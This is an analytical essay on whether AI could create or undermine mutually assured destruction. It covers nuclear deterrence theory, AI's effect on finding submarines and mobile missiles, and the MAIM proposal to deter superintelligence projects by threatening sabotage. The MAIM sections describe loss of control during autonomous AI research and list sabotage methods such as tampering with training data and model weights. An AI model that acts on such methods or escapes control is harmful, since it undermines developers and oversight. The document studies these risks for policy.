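# AI-enabled mutually assured destruction: whether it can arise, and when it needs human control

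## What mutual assured destruction requires, and three ways AI could enter it

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two rivals can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after suffering a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Neither side has a reason to attack, because an attacker cannot escape ruin. The idea grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

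Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that AI will upset the nuclear standoff. Others ask whether rivalry over advanced AI could produce its own standoff, and whether a standoff would still work if machines made the decisions. The general term AI-enabled MAD covers any standoff of mutual vulnerability in which AI is the weapon, the target or the decision-maker. To judge any version, one needs to know what nuclear MAD requires.

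### The conditions of the nuclear standoff

Two states can both have nuclear weapons without being in a state of MAD. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the United States kept a lead in numbers and capability through the 1940s and 1950s. Policy settled on the view that neither side could win a nuclear war only in the early 1960s, when that lead had largely gone.

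US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara spelled out the requirement in a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*. The country needed a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike." By unacceptable, he meant damage so severe that the aggressor's society would no longer be viable. McNamara said American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Delivering 400 of them, fewer than a fifth, on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

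Getting through was the hard part. In 1958 many commentators believed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, took apart one such claim, that ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Disperse the ten bombers and shelter them heavily, Wohlstetter replied, and each would still have roughly a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. What deters is the ability to strike second, and a force with that ability has to clear six hurdles:

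- operate stably and affordably in peacetime, without false alarms or accidents
- survive the enemy's attack
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it
- reach enemy territory
- penetrate the enemy's active defenses
- destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation

Small weaknesses compound along this chain. A force with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would deliver about a third of its weapons. The third hurdle concerns people and communications more than hardware. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* likewise insisted that the centers of responsible decision, and the network that informs them, must survive the attack they exist to deter.

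An opponent also has to believe that retaliation will follow. Henry Kissinger, quoted in MIT Technology Review, described deterrence as the product of power, the will to use it and the potential aggressor's assessment of both. If any factor is zero, deterrence fails. Will is the factor most in doubt, because a leader whose country has already been destroyed gains little by destroying another. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that leaders can threaten something short of deliberate suicide by taking steps that raise the risk of war starting by chance, then leaving it to the other side to back down.

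The victim must also know who attacked. William Lynn, US Deputy Secretary of Defense, observed in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not, a remark that opens *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023). Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes three possible errors. A government may miss an attack, as Iran's did when it blamed faulty parts for the effects of malware in its nuclear facilities. It may see an attack where there was none, or it may accuse the wrong party. The model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* shows that a defender who detects more attacks of unclear origin can end up with weaker deterrence. Any standoff that runs through computer networks has this problem of identifying the attacker, which nuclear planners facing one main adversary could mostly ignore.

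Finally, the threat works only on leaders who want to survive and are able to hold back. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine), Schelling noted that deterrence is usually said to be aimed at a rational calculator in full control of his faculties and his forces. Accidents seem to fall outside that picture, but Schelling argued that they lead to war only through the decisions they trigger, such as a decision to respond to a false radar alarm. The remedy is therefore to constrain those decisions as well as to prevent accidents. Secure forces help because a leader whose missiles will survive can wait and check whether an alarm is real.

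### Punishment and denial

MAD is a form of deterrence by punishment, which prevents an act by threatening to hurt whoever commits it. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives an everyday example of denial, in which a driver fits anti-theft devices or leaves nothing valuable in the car, and thieves look for an easier target. Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) distinguishes denial, which disrupts the attacker's military forces, from punishment, which destroys things of civilian value.

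In a nuclear standoff, a missile shield protects a country from retaliation as well as attack, so a rival may see it as preparation for a first strike. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the forces for fiscal years 1968 to 1972, McNamara wrote that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed theirs. His assessments implied that each side could keep the other vulnerable if it spent enough. He rejected a program to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible attack, calling the aim expensive and probably infeasible. He also estimated that a very extensive Soviet missile defense would cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years, and that new submarine missiles and devices to help warheads past the defenses would preserve the American ability to retaliate.

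### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compresses the nuclear calculation into one line, as a contrast to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, in Tan's usage AI that performs all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed) whose loser cannot retaliate. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the opponent, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. The expected payoff from attacking is then

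πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting preserves the peace and counts as zero. A leader is indifferent between the two when the payoff from attacking is also zero, which gives the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Only a prize larger than V* makes the attack worthwhile. With D at 1,000 and I at 1, in whatever units the leader uses to value outcomes, the threshold moves like this:

| Chance of disarming the opponent (π) | Prize needed when D = 1,000 | Prize needed when D = 2,000 |
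|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,010 | 18,010 |
| 0.5 | 1,002 | 2,002 |
| 0.9 | about 112 | about 223 |
| 0.99 | about 11 | about 21 |

At π = 0.1, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage of a nuclear retaliation, and it is hard to think of a prize that large. At π = 0.99, a prize of about 11 is enough, even though the opponent's warheads are just as destructive. Doubling their destructive power adds 9,000 to the threshold in the top row but only about 10 in the bottom row. Adding bombs therefore cannot compensate for an arsenal that would not survive an attack, as Wohlstetter argued about the ten bombers.

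Tan's formula simplifies by assuming that players are neutral toward risk, that they know π, which no real leader does, and that waiting is safe. The last assumption matters most. If a leader fears a 10 percent chance of being attacked anyway, with the same 1,000 in damage, the expected damage from waiting is 100. The threshold then falls only from 9,010 to 8,010 at π = 0.1, but from about 112 to about 1 at π = 0.9. Fear of the other side's first strike thus becomes a reason to strike first when forces are vulnerable. Strategic stability is the opposite condition, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first even in a crisis.

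Scholars dispute how much of the Cold War peace this logic explains. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books by skeptics, describes the theory they attack, which holds that secure retaliatory forces make military victory impossible, so nuclear rivals should stop competing for arms, allies and territory. In practice, the rivals kept competing. Brendan Green, one of the skeptics, points out that how well weapons could survive an attack varied over time and between the superpowers, so mutual destruction was not always assured. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, expect new technology to weaken deterrence further. All four books nonetheless concede that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* disputes the view that nuclear stalemate limits smaller wars, and argues that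 low-level aggression raises the risk of an unintentional nuclear detonation.

### Three versions with AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI to nuclear weapons and collected the common objections to the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, non-state actors do much of the research, and its development is fast and uncertain. Hatz argues that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings where the two cases differ. That seems right for MAD, provided we distinguish the three quite different situations that "AI-enabled MAD" could refer to.

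**AI inside the nuclear standoff.** The weapons stay nuclear, and AI changes how well each side can find the other's forces, detect an attack or order a response. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes effects in both directions. Machine learning could help a state locate mobile missiles and submarines, which raises π in Tan's formula. Automated warning and launch procedures could make retaliation more certain, which lowers the π that the opponent faces, but automation often fails in situations its designers did not foresee. States that already doubt their ability to retaliate are the most tempted to accept that danger. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues mostly had rule-based software in mind and thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations. The Pentagon has since moved some way toward connecting AI with nuclear operations. Fujimoto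 and Benz report that its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, in which AI helps to organize and analyze information for commanders, includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use.

**AI projects as mutually vulnerable targets.** In this version, rivals hold each other's AI programs at risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Losing a data center is far less severe than the destruction of a society, and threatening to make a project fail is closer to denial than to punishment. Hatz also cites a 2022 suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure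 might let rival AI powers coexist. Those threats would protect the same facilities that must be vulnerable for MAIM to work.

**AI systems as weapons or decision-makers.** Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, considers an AI that forms strategy and runs whole defense departments better than any human could. At the extreme, it would become a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, and would directly control nuclear strategy. Zweibelson then put superintelligent singletons decades or even centuries away. By 2026, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson expected AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less and called AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon. Such asymmetry is a problem for MAD because a side without the weapon could retaliate only if its older forces survived. A true singleton would have no rival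 left to deter. AI can also take part in decisions without being superhuman, and *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) concerns existing systems that influence whether and when states go to war.

### Control over the AI, and people in the decision

People debating AI and war often call for "human control" without specifying what humans should control. Human control over AI means that people can direct, correct and stop a system, so that it carries out their decisions. Human participation at the strategic level means that people decide whether to threaten, attack, retaliate or stop, and have the time and accurate information to do so. A country can have human control over AI without human participation at the strategic level, or the reverse.

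A government could tell an AI to launch its missiles if nuclear explosions destroy the capital. The government would control this AI, which follows its instructions and can be switched off on any ordinary day. But when the explosions came, no person would weigh the evidence or consider holding back. The instruction was at most a decision made in advance, by people who could not know the circumstances in which it would apply. In another case, a cabinet could spend an afternoon with accurate reports and decide to call off a cyber campaign, while the AI agents running the campaign carry on. The cabinet would have taken part in the strategic decision without having control over the AI.

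Military writers use another set of terms for the human role in a single action. A person is in the loop if the action cannot go ahead without that person's approval, on the loop if the person can only supervise and interrupt, and out of the loop if the person has no effective part. Horowitz and colleagues similarly distinguish supervised autonomy from full autonomy, in which a system runs without human supervision for a period of time. The human role can shrink without anyone changing the rules. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes operators "falling off the loop" as systems become too fast for human biology to keep up.

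A place in the loop also does not guarantee participation at the strategic level. An officer who has ninety seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation, and no other source of information, is in the loop only formally. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to surrender their judgment to a system. That tendency would do the most harm in a crisis. Conversely, a president may make a well-informed decision to go to war and leave thousands of later actions to machines.

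Any version of AI-enabled MAD therefore faces a test in four parts:

- **Is the destruction mutual?** Each side must be able to do the other unacceptable damage. A lost research project may not qualify.
- **Is it assured?** The means of retaliation must survive the opponent's best first move, including an attack on the people and links that would order the response.
- **Does the threat deter?** The opponent has to know about it, believe it, expect the victim to identify the attacker, and care enough about surviving to hold back.
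- **What do humans contribute?** People may supply the fear of destruction that makes the threat work, or the judgment that stops a false alarm from becoming a war. They may also be the slow link that an attacker hopes to exploit.

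## An AI lead used against an opponent's nuclear retaliation

Nuclear MAD would end if one side could attack the other's nuclear forces and escape serious retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the stakes of the AI race depend on whether a lead in AI could make that possible. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If retaliation stays secure, the winner still cannot conquer a nuclear-armed loser. It would win proxy wars more easily, since threats of nuclear war over a distant conflict aren't credible. A United States that lost the race might no longer police the globe, but it could still deter an invasion. But if AGI can neutralize arsenals, the country that gets it first could dictate terms to everyone else.

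Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure AI could do this. They argue that nuclear weapons are a primitive technology with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly, and that seawater garbles the engine noise that might reveal a submarine. But they think AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. They say people most often misjudge AI by underrating it, and next most often by assuming it can do anything.

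Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a case that needs no godlike machine. A disarming strike has to meet six requirements at once:

- keep the victim from launching on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any warhead has landed
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the silos
- intercept whatever survives
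- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept missile defenses out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has a cost advantage, which would shift to the defender if interceptors cost $100,000 each. AI that takes over most of the design, integration and compliance work could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

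Pimpale's evidence doesn't quite support a fall in the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. The cost evidence comes from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and materials. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to shrink by at least two thirds. Pimpale argues that they can shrink a lot, because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing costs spread over few units. But a country building tens of thousands of interceptors would spread those costs over many units even without AI.

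### Submarines

An attacker has to find every missile submarine on patrol and destroy them all within minutes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker probably couldn't win a meaningful victory if even one survived. If eight submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all eight is 66 percent.

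Modern submarines are hard to find because radar barely works through seawater and the ocean distorts the low-frequency sound that does travel. They are also so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, and other satellites that use lasers to search to a depth of about 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

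A country whose submarines are being hunted can jam the opponent's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that it can also use the new sensors and underwater drones to protect its own submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the drones are limited in size and power and that communicating underwater is difficult. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the threat to submarines more seriously, but calls real-time data transmission from deep water a distant aspiration.

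In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today. This is a problem for Pimpale's plan, which begins with satellites. Cheap satellites can close gaps in coverage, but they can't find a submerged submarine that leaves no usable trace. Still, some fleets have been easier to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean.

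### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. An attacker must know where each truck is and hit it before it drives away. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, reported that a truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour can be 5 kilometers away after a ten-minute missile flight. Even if the attacker knew where the truck was when it fired, covering the area the truck could reach would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. A hundred launchers would require 300 of the larger warheads. An attacker firing cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two per launcher, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would first have to move those weapons close to the launchers, which would alarm the other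 side.

AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missiles than submarines. Winter-Levy said the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an algorithm. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares the method to car insurers' phone apps, which can use speed, location and acceleration to build a behavioral profile good enough to tell a teenager's driving from a parent's. Bracken thinks the US and Chinese militaries are doing something similar to track mobile targets, using space sensors, drones and hacked phones, and that AI will unavoidably spread to nuclear forces. But the comparison makes tracking look easier than it is, because drivers choose to install the app for a discount, while missile crews try to leave no pattern at all.

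Launcher crews can cover roads with netting, deploy decoys, or move at night and under cloud. In a crisis, their government could attack the satellites. Most of these measures are cheap, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's. However, Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack could hit them there without a search.

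### Missile defense

A missile shield would protect an attacker whose first strike missed some of the opponent's weapons. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. Suppose one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads. If the misses are independent and there are no decoys, seven interceptors per warhead, or 1,400 in all, would still leave a slightly better than even chance that at least one warhead gets through. With 90 percent accuracy, 600 interceptors, or three per warhead, would reduce that chance to about 18 percent. Better guidance and a better ability to tell warheads from decoys would therefore make a shield much more effective, and AI might plausibly help with both.

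The US Golden Dome program is already pursuing space-based interceptors, and Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 of them affordable. Winter-Levy, who is much less hopeful, said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could learn to tell warheads from decoys, but rivals control much of the training data and could stage missile tests to mislead it. They could also bypass a missile shield with a nuclear-armed torpedo like Russia's Poseidon or a smuggled bomb. A shield also takes years to build, where rivals can see it.

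### Cyber attack on command and control

An attacker might prevent retaliation by disrupting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), without finding a single weapon. American NC3 has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, radars and command posts, but an attacker wouldn't need to disable them all. To launch on warning, a country must detect the attack, inform its leaders, decide, transmit the order and fire within minutes. A delay at any step might leave the missiles in their silos when the warheads arrive. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a warning system outright, but expects AI to help an attacker confuse or delay it.

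The main public evidence Pimpale cites is the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to discover software vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. It is hard to say how far this carries over to nuclear networks, which are among the best protected anywhere and may not be entirely digital. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because a discovered intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

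The defender can patch flaws, use AI to guard its networks and keep several independent communication channels. It can also arrange for retaliation to survive the loss of contact. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. A cyber attack on London's communications cannot stop that order, but the prime minister has to write the letter without knowing the circumstances in which the commander will read it.

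### Fast and autonomous weapons

Faster weapons give leaders less time to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometers in about 10 minutes. These missiles depend little on AI. AI could contribute more by guiding weapons toward moving targets and coordinating many weapons at once. Pimpale also expects errors of only a few meters, which would allow very small warheads. A nuclear first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make the taboo against using nuclear weapons easier to overcome. Geist and Lohn worried about accurate conventional weapons because a leader's threat to use them is more believable than a nuclear threat.

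In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Winter-Levy mentioned the operation as a model for getting a nuclear device past missile defenses, but it also showed how exposed aircraft on the ground are. It would be much harder for a small drone to destroy a hardened silo, let alone a submarine on patrol.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could counter drones that hunt leaders by giving more people the authority to launch, which only the president now has. Geist and Lohn proposed verifiable agreements to keep the most threatening weapons a certain distance from mobile missiles.

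### How sure an attacker would have to be

Every route has to succeed on the same day, and no one can test them together. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the hypothetical example of telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe it, and then be confident enough to fire hundreds or thousands of warheads. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

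An AI leader's ability to disarm a nuclear opponent depends largely on whether the opponent can adapt faster than the leader advances. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, which is enough time for a large response. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025, though extra warheads help only if they survive the strike.

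Pimpale expected AI that can complete multi-day software tasks to arrive in the early 2030s. It may arrive sooner, since by late 2026 the best models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But satellites and interceptors would still need factories and launches, and Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would become the bottleneck. A country could improve its analysis of data it already collects without these delays. Winter-Levy warned that rivals might not notice such an improvement, whereas they would almost certainly notice a new missile shield or a large network of ocean sensors.

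On this evidence, an AI lead looks unlikely to end nuclear MAD between the largest powers soon. Mobile missiles are the most exposed. A small arsenal without a reliable submarine force is much more vulnerable than a large one spread over land, sea and air.

### The effect of confidence and fear

Horowitz focuses more on how secure each government feels than on what AI can do. As in the 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green, he argues that states that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to take risks with automation. He now names North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples, and sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as consistent with its having weaker conventional forces than the United States.

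Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. Automation bias is most likely while a technology is new. A "trust gap" follows, in which people doubt systems that have become reliable. With experience, their trust comes to match the systems' performance. The first period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but too little trust can also do harm if leaders ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

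Horowitz's argument is a good reply to the claim that AI must destabilize the nuclear balance, but it is less reassuring when one state has a large lead in AI. It treats a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate as independent of AI, but a rival's AI can lower that confidence. The state whose forces are easiest to find is then also the most likely to use AI recklessly in its own nuclear forces.

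Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." Some of their workshop participants doubted that AI could overcome poor data and decoys. Others thought that opponents would learn to fool it, which might restore confidence in hidden forces. But a government cannot check its rival's secret systems, so it has to plan for the possibility that they work. The United States wanted to find the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China feared that the same technology would eventually threaten theirs.

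Frightened governments can respond in several ways:

- **Build more weapons.** FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies this as one way to offset better tracking, and a cause of arms races.
- **Disperse.** Launchers are safer outside their garrisons, but sending them out during a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. A rival with a plan to destroy them in garrison would have to act before they left.
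- **Delegate launch authority.** If officers can fire without the president, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. It also means that more people can start a nuclear war, by mistake or on purpose. Goldstein and Salib raise the possibility that some states might go further and automate retaliation.
- **Launch sooner.** Geist and Lohn thought that worries about mobile missiles had led Russia to reinvest in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Its silos would be unlikely to survive an attack on their own, so Russia would be under pressure to launch while the attack was still under way.

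A deliberate first strike by the weaker side is harder to explain. Under Tan's first-strike threshold, fear of being attacked justifies striking only when there is a good chance of disarming the opponent, and a country far behind in AI would rarely have that chance. If it struck first, it would bring on the destruction it feared. A more likely path to war is a false alarm in a country that has decided to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Such a war could begin even if the rival's AI never worked as well as feared.

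### Mutually assured debilitation

The Strategist's *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024) proposes using the same technologies to replace nuclear deterrence with something less deadly, "mutually assured debilitation." Each side would threaten to paralyze the other's armed forces with cyber attacks, electromagnetic pulses and conventional weapons. AI would find the targets and time the strikes, and drones hidden in advance would survive a first attack and retaliate when ordered.

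Both sides could suffer damage, but an aggressor might accept it for a large enough prize, since a country can rebuild a paralyzed army. If D in Tan's formula falls from 1,000 to 10, the prize needed at even odds of disarming the opponent drops from 1,002 to 12. The Strategist concedes that states might start such a war with less forethought than a nuclear one.

Retaliation is not assured either. The proposal needs AI that can find an enemy's critical forces within minutes, and drones that the enemy's equally good AI cannot find. If the AI can find those forces but the drones can also be found, whoever strikes first wins. The drones also wait for an order, which may never come because leadership and communications are among the first targets. To retaliate without that order, the drones would have to act on their own. And if the two countries still have nuclear weapons, an attack on leadership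 and communications would be hard to distinguish from the start of a nuclear first strike.

More modest versions keep nuclear weapons in the background. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing nuclear weapons in nuclear deterrence*, argue for including conventional strikes on nuclear forces in US alliance strategy in East Asia, where they think relying too heavily on nuclear weapons may worsen tensions with China. Global Security Review's *Deterrence Without Resolve Is No Deterrence at All* (2026) objects that conventional weapons do not remove the need for political will, because deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. Secrecy makes it harder to convince a rival that debilitation is possible. A rival can count missile submarines in port, but hidden drones and unused malware deter only if the rival believes in them, and revealing them would help the rival defeat them.

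## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also try to stop it before it succeeds. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence on that option and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If all states know that their rivals would sabotage such a project, they may all be deterred from attempting one.

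### Why a rival's success and failure are both threats

A rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could invent weapons faster than other countries could respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck another country's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, though its target's nuclear missiles would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize the missiles too.

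If the rival loses control of its superintelligence, the AI itself endangers every country, including the rival's allies. The paper argues that this could easily happen during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times, which would equal the labor of a million people. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. With today's safeguards, according to the paper, a recursion at full speed would probably lead to loss of control.

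The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent if the alternative was to lose. Other countries would share that risk with no say in it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

The fear of losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is the weaker part of the argument. A country leading in AI would struggle to disarm a large nuclear power any time soon. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, also doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that recursive AI development could turn a short lead into an insurmountable one. Even then, secure nuclear missiles would deter an invasion, but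 they would not help against an AI that nobody controls.

### From espionage to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the ways of interfering with a project as a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and break into their phones. The paper thinks a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an AI behaves. They might also make chips fail more often, so that training produces a mediocre model.
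3. **Overt cyberattack.** Attackers delete code, or disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attack.** A state strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** A state attacks many data centers at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper expresses hope that states can stay on the lower steps and describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer with a disappointing model may never learn why. This makes covert sabotage safer for the saboteur but also a poor warning, because a government that blames bad luck will pay for another run.

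### Whether MAIM already exists

The paper presents MAIM as a description of the world today. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. A state seeking an AI monopoly must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, even without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI labs is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

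Those facts show that sabotage is possible, but deterrence also requires the rival to expect it. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. But preparing an attack in secret doesn't warn anyone. In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja noted that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quoted two of their chief executives discussing AI-led research. Companies that expected foreign governments to sabotage a recursion would probably be quieter about their plans.

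The historical evidence for the proposal is mixed. The paper notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their arsenals. Israel and the United States have been more willing to attack Iran's program. Hendrycks and Khoja use this as their analogy for MAIM, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

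By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", which their proposals were meant to turn into a more stable form of deterrence. This claim is more modest than the original and easier to believe.

### Measures to keep it stable

The proposals draw on Cold War practice. The superpowers limited their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and so stayed vulnerable to each other. Under MAIM, states would similarly agree not to fortify their data centers. They would explain what might provoke each step on the ladder and build large data centers far from cities. To reduce the need for missiles, they would develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack. They would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which might not respond to threats.

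Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests off-switches that would let several states halt a project together. It predicts that the standoff won't last for decades. States would use the time to develop verification, and could then build more capable AI with less fear of attack.

Some of these measures work against each other. A strike on a data center in a desert would kill fewer civilians, which would also make it easier for a leader to order. The paper recommends keeping data centers vulnerable to rival governments but tightly securing model weights against terrorists, and many of the security measures that stop terrorists would also hinder foreign spies.

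### How MAIM differs from nuclear MAD

The two standoffs have similar names, but they work differently:

| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes an attack | A nuclear first strike | An AI project that looks like an imminent threat |
| When the attack comes | After the victim has suffered | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its society | Mainly the project, money and time |
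| How the threat works | Punishment | Mainly denial |
| What the threatening state needs | Forces and leaders that survive a first strike | The ability to find and disrupt the project in time |
| Whether the target must know who attacked | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, if the only aim is to make the project fail |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No destabilizing superintelligence project for some years |

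Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They argue that MAIM does not need a secure second strike, because states would disrupt a project without waiting for an attack. They also argue that it does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project regardless of who the saboteur is.

The proposal is right about denial, but it also calls for states to use sabotage to communicate, with each step showing more alarm and a readiness to go further. A government can't get that message if it thinks the sabotage was an accident or blames the wrong country.

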